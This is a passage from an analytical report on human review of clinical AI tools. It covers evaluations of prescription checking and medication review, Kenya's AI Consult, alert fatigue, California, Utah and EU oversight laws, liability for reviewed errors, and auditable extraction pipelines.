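| Inappropriate prescriptions missed (of 62) | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) | 9 | 15 | 5 |

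Review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription. The pharmacists dismissed ten of the model's 15 false alarms and accepted the other five. They also dismissed one real alert, their only miss.

Those counts imply that the assisted pharmacists' final list contained only prescriptions the model had flagged, and none of the 136 it had passed. By the senior pharmacists' standard, all 136 were appropriate, so leaving them out wasn't a mistake. But when the same two pharmacists worked without the model, they had objected to nine appropriate prescriptions. Perhaps the package inserts settled their doubts, or perhaps the pharmacists stopped looking closely at prescriptions without an alert. Liu and colleagues see a real risk of the second and recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

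The task was also narrower than the one in Singapore. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, a mismatch that can often be checked against the insert. The sample contained no significant drug interactions, and the software had no data on allergies, kidney function or earlier medication.

### Real NHS records and the problem of context

A model performs much worse when it has to interpret a patient's whole coded history. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave records from Cheshire and Merseyside to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One experienced clinician then assessed its output for 277 patients, deliberately chosen to include both simple and complex cases.

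The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and passed 59 of the 71 who didn't, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.1%. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and got both the problems and the remedy right in 71 of those patients. Together with the 59 it correctly passed, this means its output was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%.

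The researchers classified 178 failures, of which only 25 (14%) were factual errors. For example, the model variously described Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, as containing a blood thinner, a calcium channel blocker and an opioid. Looking the brand up in a drug dictionary would prevent such errors.

The other 153 (86%) came from misjudging the situation. One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although its prompt had explained that doctors often combine tablets in this way. A frail 80-year-old woman had come off four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all four. In another case, the model correctly recommended taking a woman off amitriptyline, but told her clinicians to stop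 it at once instead of tapering the dose.

The exact split may be off for two reasons. The prompt required specific, decisive action and didn't allow the model to only refer the patient to a specialist, which may have encouraged the most common failure, acting before gathering more information. The researchers also counted nine missed safety concerns as overconfidence, including methotrexate prescribed without the folic acid that should accompany it. Even if all nine were gaps in knowledge, factual failures would make up only 19% of the total.

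The data contained no free-text notes, which may have explained why the woman's heart drugs were stopped. This is a more serious objection, but the clinician worked from the same coded data and still recognised that restarting them all was a bad idea. Better retrieval of drug facts would therefore not fix most of these failures, though retrieving the missing notes might help.

The 100% sensitivity deserves less trust because the clinician read the model's answer before judging each patient, and it is easy to overlook problems in a patient the model has just passed. When the researchers ran the model ten more times on each patient, it raised a concern in 37% of the runs on patients it had first passed. They estimated that its accuracy over repeated runs would be 87.8%, compared with 95.7% for the answers the clinician had seen. They treated the 7.9-point gap as a minimum estimate of how much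 seeing those answers influenced the clinician.

### AI Consult in Kenya: fewer errors, no clear change for patients

In these three studies, the reviewer had the model's opinion from the start. With AI Consult, the clinician works first and the model then checks that work. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it with clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and see patients on their own.

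When an officer finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer can then leave the decision unchanged. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed the defect without AI Consult.

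Two large studies measured the effects on clinicians and patients separately. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation.

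| | Korom and colleagues | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visits analysed | 39,849 | 9,347 |
| Effect on clinicians | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better ratings for diagnoses, treatment plans and notes |
| Patients who did badly, with AI Consult | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% with treatment failure |
| Patients who did badly, without it | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. In the trial, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

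The evidence for effects on clinicians is more convincing, though it comes from doctors' ratings of written records. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote down rather than what they did. The trial found no improvement in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition.

The trial was also too small to settle whether patients benefit. Most people who visit these clinics get better whether or not the officer makes a mistake. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If treatment failure instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial would need about 85,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and nearly 130,000 after allowing for patients of the same officer tending to have similar results.

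A checker can also add errors, as an earlier version of AI Consult did. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The software made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final record. It also led clinicians to remove an existing risk completely in 118 visits. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits.

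### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or trivial warnings start to dismiss them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ong and colleagues cite evidence that doctors override as many as 95% of the alerts from older, rule-based prescribing software.

In the Chinese sample, where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, four in five of the model's alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that only about 53% of the same model's alerts would be correct if 10% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and 35% if 5% were.

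A more sensitive checker can therefore leave more errors behind. The figures below are invented, for a clinic with 1,000 visits and 100 errors.

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms | 20 | 270 |
| Share of correct alerts that clinicians act on | 70% | 30% |
| Errors corrected | 42 | 27 |
| Errors left | 58 | 73 |

During testing at Penda, red alerts appeared so often for gaps in the patient's history that the team relaxed the threshold. At one stage, acknowledging one alert could trigger another.

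Even with the right threshold, officers needed encouragement to act on the alerts. In the first weeks of the earlier study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The figure fell to 20% for officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% for the rest. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The share of these visits that triggered a red alert on the first pass fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as learning.

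A better score could partly reflect officers learning how to clear alerts. An officer can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by writing more in the notes, and a score based on cleared alerts rises either way. It also rises when an officer follows a wrong alert. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything.

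Wrong red alerts seem to be uncommon, however. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers, who had no added incentive to use the tool, followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, so ignored good advice was a bigger problem than bad advice.

A green tick can also mislead an officer who takes it to mean that the treatment is correct. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that AI Consult had left green for treatment, compared with 68% of those left red.

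### Who should judge first?

A clinician who commits to a decision before reading the model's opinion should be less swayed by it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order matters with 70 physicians, who diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who read the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources alone.

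On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that read the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. This result doesn't show that reading the model's analysis first is safer in general. The model alone scored 87%, so physicians who deferred to it usually did better. If the model is weaker than the clinician, as Claude may have been on local dosing, deferring to it would do harm.

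When the model goes second, the clinician's answer can sway it. In a sample of 58 cases that GPT-4 was supposed to analyse independently, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A second opinion that repeats the first may make a physician more confident without making the diagnosis more likely to be right.

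AI Consult has the same problem, since it works from what the officer has typed. If the officer never records a symptom, the software can't flag a diagnosis that ignores it. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which AI Consult couldn't have helped, because the record lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

Software could avoid some of this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the clinician's decision, and by hiding the analysis until the clinician has entered that decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians answered before consulting the model. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they consulted it, and fell in 12.

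## Laws that require or reward human review

Few laws specify in this much detail when a clinician should form a judgement. Most either require a licensed person to review certain outputs or give organisations some advantage for arranging a review, without defining what a review consists of. California has laws of both kinds.

### California's disclaimer and the way around it

AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024), the text in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, requires each message to carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. In a letter or email the disclaimer goes at the top, and in a live chat it stays on the screen throughout. Messages about scheduling and billing are exempt.

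An organisation can leave all of this out if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The provider doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor, and the definition also covers nurses, pharmacists and therapists. The statute doesn't specify how long a review should take, whether the reviewer must open the chart, or what record to keep.

In the experiment with simulated messages, 15 of 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis. A physician who reads the draft about stomach viruses, makes the same mistake and sends it has arguably met the law's condition. The family would get advice that could lead to the child's death, with no notice that software had written it.

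The exemption gives hospitals a reason to have someone read every draft, but it also means patients learn of the software's role only when nobody has checked the message. Patients would learn more from a notice that AI drafted the message and a named nurse reviewed it, though hospitals would then lose the reward for reviewing.

AB 3030 doesn't cover a scribe's note or a discharge letter to a family doctor, since neither is a message to the patient.

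### Insurers' software may approve care but not refuse it

SB 1120, which also took effect in January 2025, requires human review when a health insurer turns down a treatment request as not medically necessary. According to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*, a physician or other qualified provider "with expertise in the specific clinical issues at hand" must review any denial, delay or modification. The insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only what happened to similar patients. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that insurers have disclosure and audit duties.

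The law lets insurers use software to approve requests without human review. This makes sense for insurance because a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of care. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, said in a statement from his office that AI "should not be the final say" on the care a patient receives.

SB 1120 is stricter than AB 3030 about who reviews, but it sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one physician can sign in an hour. An insurer could comply even if its physician agreed with the software every time.

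### From exercising judgement to being able to

A newer California law, AB 1979, covers decisions about care more generally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and it takes effect in January 2027. When software informs a patient's care, the hospital or clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that the licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement.

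The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes amendments that removed from the bill a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The amendments also replaced wording about professionals exercising judgement with wording about their ability to do so. Under the new version, a hospital could comply even if its doctors never overrode the software, as long as they were free to.

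Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they worked with a systematically biased model. Opponents, including the health records company Epic, objected that the bill was too rigid and did not distinguish software that informs decisions from software that replaces them. The hospital association moved to neutral after the amendments.

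The July version of the bill also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence. It exempted documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as automatic reminders. It is debatable whether an AI scribe qualifies for this exemption, because writing a note requires deciding which of the patient's remarks matter.

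### Software that a clinician could check

US federal law rewards software makers for making human review possible, even if no one carries it out. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so it isn't regulated as one. To qualify, the software must support health professionals rather than patients, and it can't analyse medical images. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, it must also let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

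The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January that replaced a version from three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

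According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, since a clinician with only seconds to act can't check much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical" and that the guidance contains little about AI specifically.

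The ramipril error from the NHS study, in which the model mistook two tablet strengths for a duplication, shows why a reviewer needs to see the patient information behind a recommendation. A pharmacist who sees both prescriptions beside the recommendation can work out that the doctor meant the patient to take both, but one who sees only "duplicate drug, stop the smaller tablet" has to look everything up again. A general description of how the developers trained the model wouldn't help, because it contains nothing about this patient.

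A language model can write a convincing reason for a recommendation even when that reason has little to do with how the model arrived at it. A pharmacist can check whether the reason is medically sound, but shouldn't assume that the recommendation was actually based on it.

The 2026 guidance is also more permissive than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A single recommendation may suit cases with only one sensible option, but it leaves the reviewer with no alternative to compare it with.

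All of this concerns what the maker intends and designs, so a hospital doesn't have to show that its clinicians review the recommendations, and the maker doesn't have to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians accept. A scribe that only writes up a visit makes no recommendation, so this condition seldom matters for it. Biro and colleagues note that there is no standard evaluation of scribes, so health systems must rely on the vendors' tests or run their own, which most US providers may be unable to do.

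### Europe's rules for the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, though this awareness doesn't guarantee that a doctor will catch a wrong dose.

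Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months. A doctor could argue that "support" includes enough time to read the output, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time. The logs could help an auditor find out what the software produced, although the Act doesn't require a hospital to keep every draft and edit.

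Neither article applies yet. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Even then, the articles will cover only some clinical text tools. A medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, and EU device law generally requires that assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

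| Tool | Likely position under Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Software that checks prescriptions against a patient's history | High-risk, as a medical device |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | High-risk, as a listed use |
| Scribe that also suggests diagnoses | Probably high-risk, as a medical device |
| Scribe or discharge tool that only drafts a document | Probably outside both articles |
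| Extraction of chart data for research | Usually outside both articles |

The articles will often not cover tools whose main safeguard is the signing clinician, because the Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose and a plain record doesn't look like a treatment decision. But the next doctor who prescribes from a note that omits an allergy will treat the note as complete.

NHS England's guidance on scribes covers part of this gap in Britain. It requires clinicians to check every note and expects any scribe that summarises with generative AI to have at least the lowest class of medical device registration. Manufacturers can certify that class themselves, so registration adds less than it might seem to. The guidance isn't a statute, but NHS organisations have a strong reason to follow it, because departing from it would be hard to defend after a patient came to harm.

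The CIOMS report on drug safety has no legal force either, and it is more flexible than NHS England's guidance because it lets companies reduce human review over time. One likely reason is that a drug company works with thousands of reports and can measure its software's error rate on a sample, while a scribe's error may harm the one patient whose note contains it. In both cases, using software doesn't change existing duties to outside parties, so a company that fails to report a serious side effect can't excuse itself by blaming its software.

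### Utah's plan to stop reviewing each renewal

Utah is testing the opposite approach, in which the law lets companies drop human review. A state office created in 2024 can temporarily waive regulations for companies that want to try out AI. Its agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, covers renewals of existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

In Doctronic's Utah pilot, a patient chooses a drug to renew, and a chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in health. The software then either recommends a renewal or sends the patient to a doctor. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the pilot to 191 common drugs and excluded all injections.

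The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. The patient numbers come from a summary of the agreement by Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, soon after the software issues it |
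| Three | All later patients | A random sample |

Physicians would therefore stop approving renewals in advance in phase two and no longer review every one in phase three. The company has to demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before it moves to the next phase.

Other accounts give different terms. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which could total thousands. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. If that is right, physicians would review renewals for roughly 100 of those 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

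Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for an immediate suspension in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused the request, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That defence is fair for phase one but would no longer apply once phase two began.

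### What the first five months of renewals measured

The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which then went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

Out of every 100 renewals the software recommended, the first physician questioned about nine. The second agreed with the software on about six of those, leaving about three that neither physician would have approved as they stood. If two physicians each questioned 9% of renewals at random, they would both question the same one less than 1% of the time. The actual rate of about 3% suggests that some of the objections were about real problems with the case and not just differences in caution.

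The 97% is also generous, because a second opinion could only raise it. No second physician reviewed the 91 renewals that the first had approved, though one might have questioned some of them.

A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a recent kidney problem and the chatbot has no access to the hospital record, both the software and the physician may approve the drug. In May 2026, the state considered making access to the patient's existing record a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*). A later State of Utah presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, lists improved requirements for health records and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

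The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use without review. The sample size supports that view. If the software made a dangerous recommendation for one patient in every thousand, physicians would have only a 22% chance of finding any such patients among the first 250, and only a 71% chance after the next 1,000, even if they recognised every dangerous renewal they saw.

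Physicians agreed with 69% of the software's renewal refusals that they assessed and called the other 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. But a looser version would approve renewals for some patients whom the earlier version had sent to a doctor, so the phase-one results wouldn't fully apply to it.

Like SB 1120, Utah's plan sends refusals to a person and could eventually let approvals through without human review. But the risks are different, because an unnecessary refusal in Utah usually leads to a video call with a doctor, while a wrong approval can keep someone on a drug that has begun to harm them.

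After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About seven months in, physicians still had to approve every prescription renewal, so the published results can't show what happens without that approval.

Utah is expanding its pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on. Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

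### Who answers for a reviewed error

Suppose an AI-drafted discharge summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. A doctor signs it, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin to the patient, who has a severe reaction.

The patient could bring a claim against the doctor who signed, who had a duty to take reasonable care over the document. The hospital may also be liable, both because employers usually answer for their staff's negligence and because it chose the software and decided how much time doctors had to check it. A claim against the vendor might argue that the software was defective or that the company had exaggerated its accuracy. (The prescribing doctor might share the blame for not asking about allergies.)

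Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out how to divide the liability, mostly because nobody has brought them the question yet.

The signature makes the doctor an obvious person to sue, since it shows that she had the chance to correct the error. The vendor could also use it in its defence, by arguing that her failure to spot the omission was a "superseding cause". In US law, this is a later event that breaks the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm.

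California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Another bill, AB 2575, would also have ruled out the superseding-cause defence for decision support software, according to its official summary on CalMatters. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. The hospital association had objected to a different part of the bill. Its spokesman, David Simon, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician who overrode the software and harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions" (*AB 2575 rage against the machine*). The bill's supporters wanted to protect nurses who use their own judgement.

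The veto leaves the defence available, but the defence may not succeed. Courts generally don't treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if the first party could have foreseen it. When published experiments show doctors missing many of the errors in drafts, a vendor will find it hard to argue that a missed error was unforeseeable.

A new directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 will make it easier for patients to claim compensation from software vendors. It counts software as a product, and people harmed by a defective product can claim without proving that its maker was negligent. In England, patients treated in hospital usually claim against the NHS trust instead of the individual doctor. NHS England warns trusts that they may still be liable when they use AI, and that there is little case law on this.

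Utah's agreement with Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, waives some enforcement of licensing rules but leaves harmed patients' legal remedies in place, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. A patient could therefore have someone to claim against even if no physician had approved the renewal, though nobody has tested this in court.

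### Blame and recourse

Critics of mandatory review argue that requiring a clinician's signature can shift blame to the clinician without making the patient safer. In response to errors in the AI scribes it approved, Ontario put the responsibility on doctors but didn't give them more time or better software.

A rule that makes only the signer pay for errors also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent them. Suppose doctors catch a third of the errors in their drafts. If the vendor halves the number of errors, or doctors double their catch rate to two thirds, a third of the original errors remain in the signed documents. The rule encourages the second change even when the first would be much easier.

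The best argument for requiring human review is that a named person gives patients recourse. A patient can ask the doctor what happened, complain to a licensing board and make a claim, without proving a defect in software they can't inspect. The American College of Physicians wants a physician to remain accountable for each prescription renewal in Utah, partly because a routine request can give the physician a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

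This argument strongly supports making someone accountable for each output, but it gives weaker support for making the signer solely accountable. An insured hospital or vendor can also pay compensation, often more easily than an individual can. The clinician adds a professional licence that a board can revoke and an explanation of why they approved the text.

A fairer rule would make each party liable for what it controls. The doctor would be liable for a careless review, the vendor for errors it could reasonably have prevented, and the hospital for its doctors' working conditions. A hospital that expected a doctor to sign 20 notes in ten minutes could not then use the signature as a defense.

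## What extractors, retrieval and provenance add to accuracy and auditability

The pipelines described so far differ widely in how much the software checks before a person sees the output and in what an auditor can examine.

| Pipeline | Machine checks | Person's role | Record left behind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's MEDIC | Drug catalogue, five guardrails, comparison with the typed text | Technician uses or ignores the suggestion, pharmacist checks every order | Output of every stage, for cases in the review queue | One faulty rule can spoil both the suggestion and the flag |
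| GSK's report translation | Distance check, drug dictionary, highlighting of uncertain words | Safety staff correct the translation | Both texts and a check that anyone can repeat | Misses swapped drugs and most errors that don't involve drug names |
| Boston skin-reaction review | A second prompt checks the verdict | Reviewer accepts or changes the verdict | Verdict and excerpts | Reviewers may share the model's errors |
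| HARMON-E | Rules for types, dates and duplicates | Abstractor approves, edits or adds entries | Each entry, its source passage and the decision | Approval rates hide the errors abstractors miss |
| Flatiron's VALID | Plausibility checks on the whole dataset | Experts abstract a sample | Scores for the dataset | Single wrong entries get through |
| NYU discharge drafts | None described | Doctor edits the draft | Draft and edited text, later with citations | Events in the wrong order |
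| Drafted replies to patients | None described for clinical content | Doctor edits the draft or starts afresh | Draft and sent reply | Questions the draft should have asked |
| AI scribes | Few | Clinician edits and signs | Signed note, often without the recording | The main check is memory |
| Singapore medication review | None (the model is the check) | Pharmacist decides with the model's report | Report and final answer | Bad dosing advice can sway the pharmacist |

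Pipelines with more machine checks tend to leave better records, because each check compares something definite, such as a dose or a drug name, that software can store. The table can't show which design is most accurate, because each team used different text and counted errors differently. Comparing accuracy would require experiments that run several designs on the same text.

### Searching by clinical term

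In *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested a system called CLEAR on about 20,000 real notes. CLEAR uses a small model to list the clinical terms in the notes. It picks the terms relevant to a question, adds synonyms from a medical dictionary and from GPT-4, and extracts about 150 words on either side of each match. A language model then answers the question from those excerpts.

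The team compared CLEAR with searching by meaning, as the Boston system does, and with giving the model the whole note. The figures are averages across six models and 18 facts, such as whether the patient was homeless or had pneumonia.

| | CLEAR | Search by meaning | Whole note |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Tokens read per note | 1,100 | 3,800 | 6,100 |
| Seconds per note | 5.0 | 17.4 | 20.1 |

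When the researchers removed the extractor and relied on the dictionary and GPT-4's synonyms, GPT-4's F1 on 13 of the facts fell from 0.97 to 0.86. F1 for substance use disorder fell by 0.40 because clinicians had used wording that neither source supplied.

CLEAR should also be easier to audit, because an auditor can see which term retrieved each excerpt. Semantic search ranks passages by numerical similarity, which is much harder to explain.

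These were older models answering simple questions about single notes. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, gave nine newer models 508 questions about whole charts, with a median of 400 notes per patient. Searching the charts by meaning did at least as well as filling the prompt with the most recent notes and used 69% fewer tokens. It raised the share of relevant facts in the answers by 18 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap model, but by only 3 to 6 points for two other cheap models.

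Letting the model run its own searches in several rounds was no better than a single semantic search, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it was 8 points worse than using recent notes. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) found that outside medicine, too, a simple search that kept passages in their original order matched or beat more complex methods.

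The best set-up, Opus 4.7 with recent notes, included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. This figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because clinicians can reasonably disagree about what belongs in an answer. The models rarely invented facts. In a sample of answers, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the chart.

A stored list of retrieved passages helps an auditor explain an omission. If the crucial note is not on the list, the search failed, and *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* points out that no model can recover from such a failure. If the note is on the list, the model overlooked it.

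### Leaving dates to fixed code

The invented heart-failure patient needed a blood test within a week. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) describes a pipeline for this kind of instruction. A small model marks the action ("blood test") and the time phrase ("within a week") and links them. Fixed rules then turn the time phrase into a date.

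On 259 test notes, the pipeline had an F1 of 0.997 for complete pairs of action and date. GPT-4o-mini and a specially trained Llama 3 model, which both wrote the dates directly, scored 0.53 and 0.51. They named the action well (0.96 and 0.99) but often got the date wrong. For example, Llama 3 turned "ten mos" into 182 days.

If the pipeline produces a wrong date, it marked the wrong phrase, linked the phrase to the wrong action or applied a bad rule. An auditor can inspect each of these steps, but has only the date itself to examine when a language model writes it directly.

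However, the accuracy gap is probably inflated, because the notes were synthetic and the scoring counted a month as exactly 30 days, as the pipeline's rules do. The same calendar day two months later is usually 61 or 62 days away, so a language model that gave this sensible answer got no credit. This doesn't explain all of the errors, since the language models' dates were off by an average of 6 to 24 days.

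Real notes are also messier. In the 20 that Laufer and colleagues examined, only 19 of 48 follow-up instructions fitted the pipeline's categories. The rest included changes to drug doses and advice to return if symptoms got worse. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with a calculator would have most of the pipeline's advantage, so their results support doing the arithmetic in code more than they support using this particular pipeline.

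### Filling in a form for a separate predictor

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) goes further and takes the whole decision away from the language model. In its system for children with suspected appendicitis, a small Llama model fills in a form with symptoms, blood results and ultrasound findings. Fixed rules blank out impossible values, such as a temperature of 50 °C. A separate statistical model, trained on 580 patients from one German hospital, then calculates the risk.

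The researchers tested it on 301 patients from another German hospital, 230 of whom had appendicitis.

| | Hybrid system | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed (of 230) | 15 | 78 | 76 |
| False alarms (of 71) | 43 | 10 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |

Missing fewer cases is valuable because a delay can allow the appendix to burst. But diagnosing appendicitis in every child would miss no cases and be right 76.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two halves of each patient's story, the hybrid's accuracy fell to that same 76.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose to 79.7%. At the first hospital, the hybrid remained well ahead after the same swap.

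These stories were also synthetic. The researchers generated them from tables of real patient data, so the text had few of the gaps and abbreviations of real notes. The predictor had also learned from 580 cases, while the language models diagnosed without any such training. The training data may therefore explain more of the result than the design does.

The form makes the system easier to audit, as two problems in the published paper show. The form includes the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. If the predictor used that field, its reported accuracy is too high. The paper also says the hybrid used one predictor, but the hybrid's four counts at the second hospital are identical to those of another. Readers can spot both problems because they can compare the inputs and counts. A bare diagnosis from a language model would give them much less to examine.

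### Rules, a model or both

Most hospital documents mix simple fields with difficult prose, so one extraction method rarely suits the whole document. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converts 300,720 discharge summaries from a public research dataset into tables, using a method chosen for each section.

| Section | Method | Handled by rules alone | Accuracy of the model's output, per item |
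|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Rules | 100% | Does not apply |
| Allergies | Rules, then the model if they fail | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Discharge condition | Rules, then the model if they fail | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Major procedures | Rules, then the model if they fail | 20.0% | 98.3% |
| Discharge medications | Model | None | 97.2% |
| Test results | Model | None | 92.2% |
| Hospital course | Copied unchanged | Does not apply | Does not apply |

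For the discharge condition, the rules extract every phrase they recognise. If any text is left over, the model reads the whole section.

The run cost €1,894.61, or about 0.6 cents per summary. The rules saved €321.24 compared with using the model for everything except the simplest and copied sections, probably less than they cost to write. A better reason to use rules is that they give the same result every time and anyone can read them.

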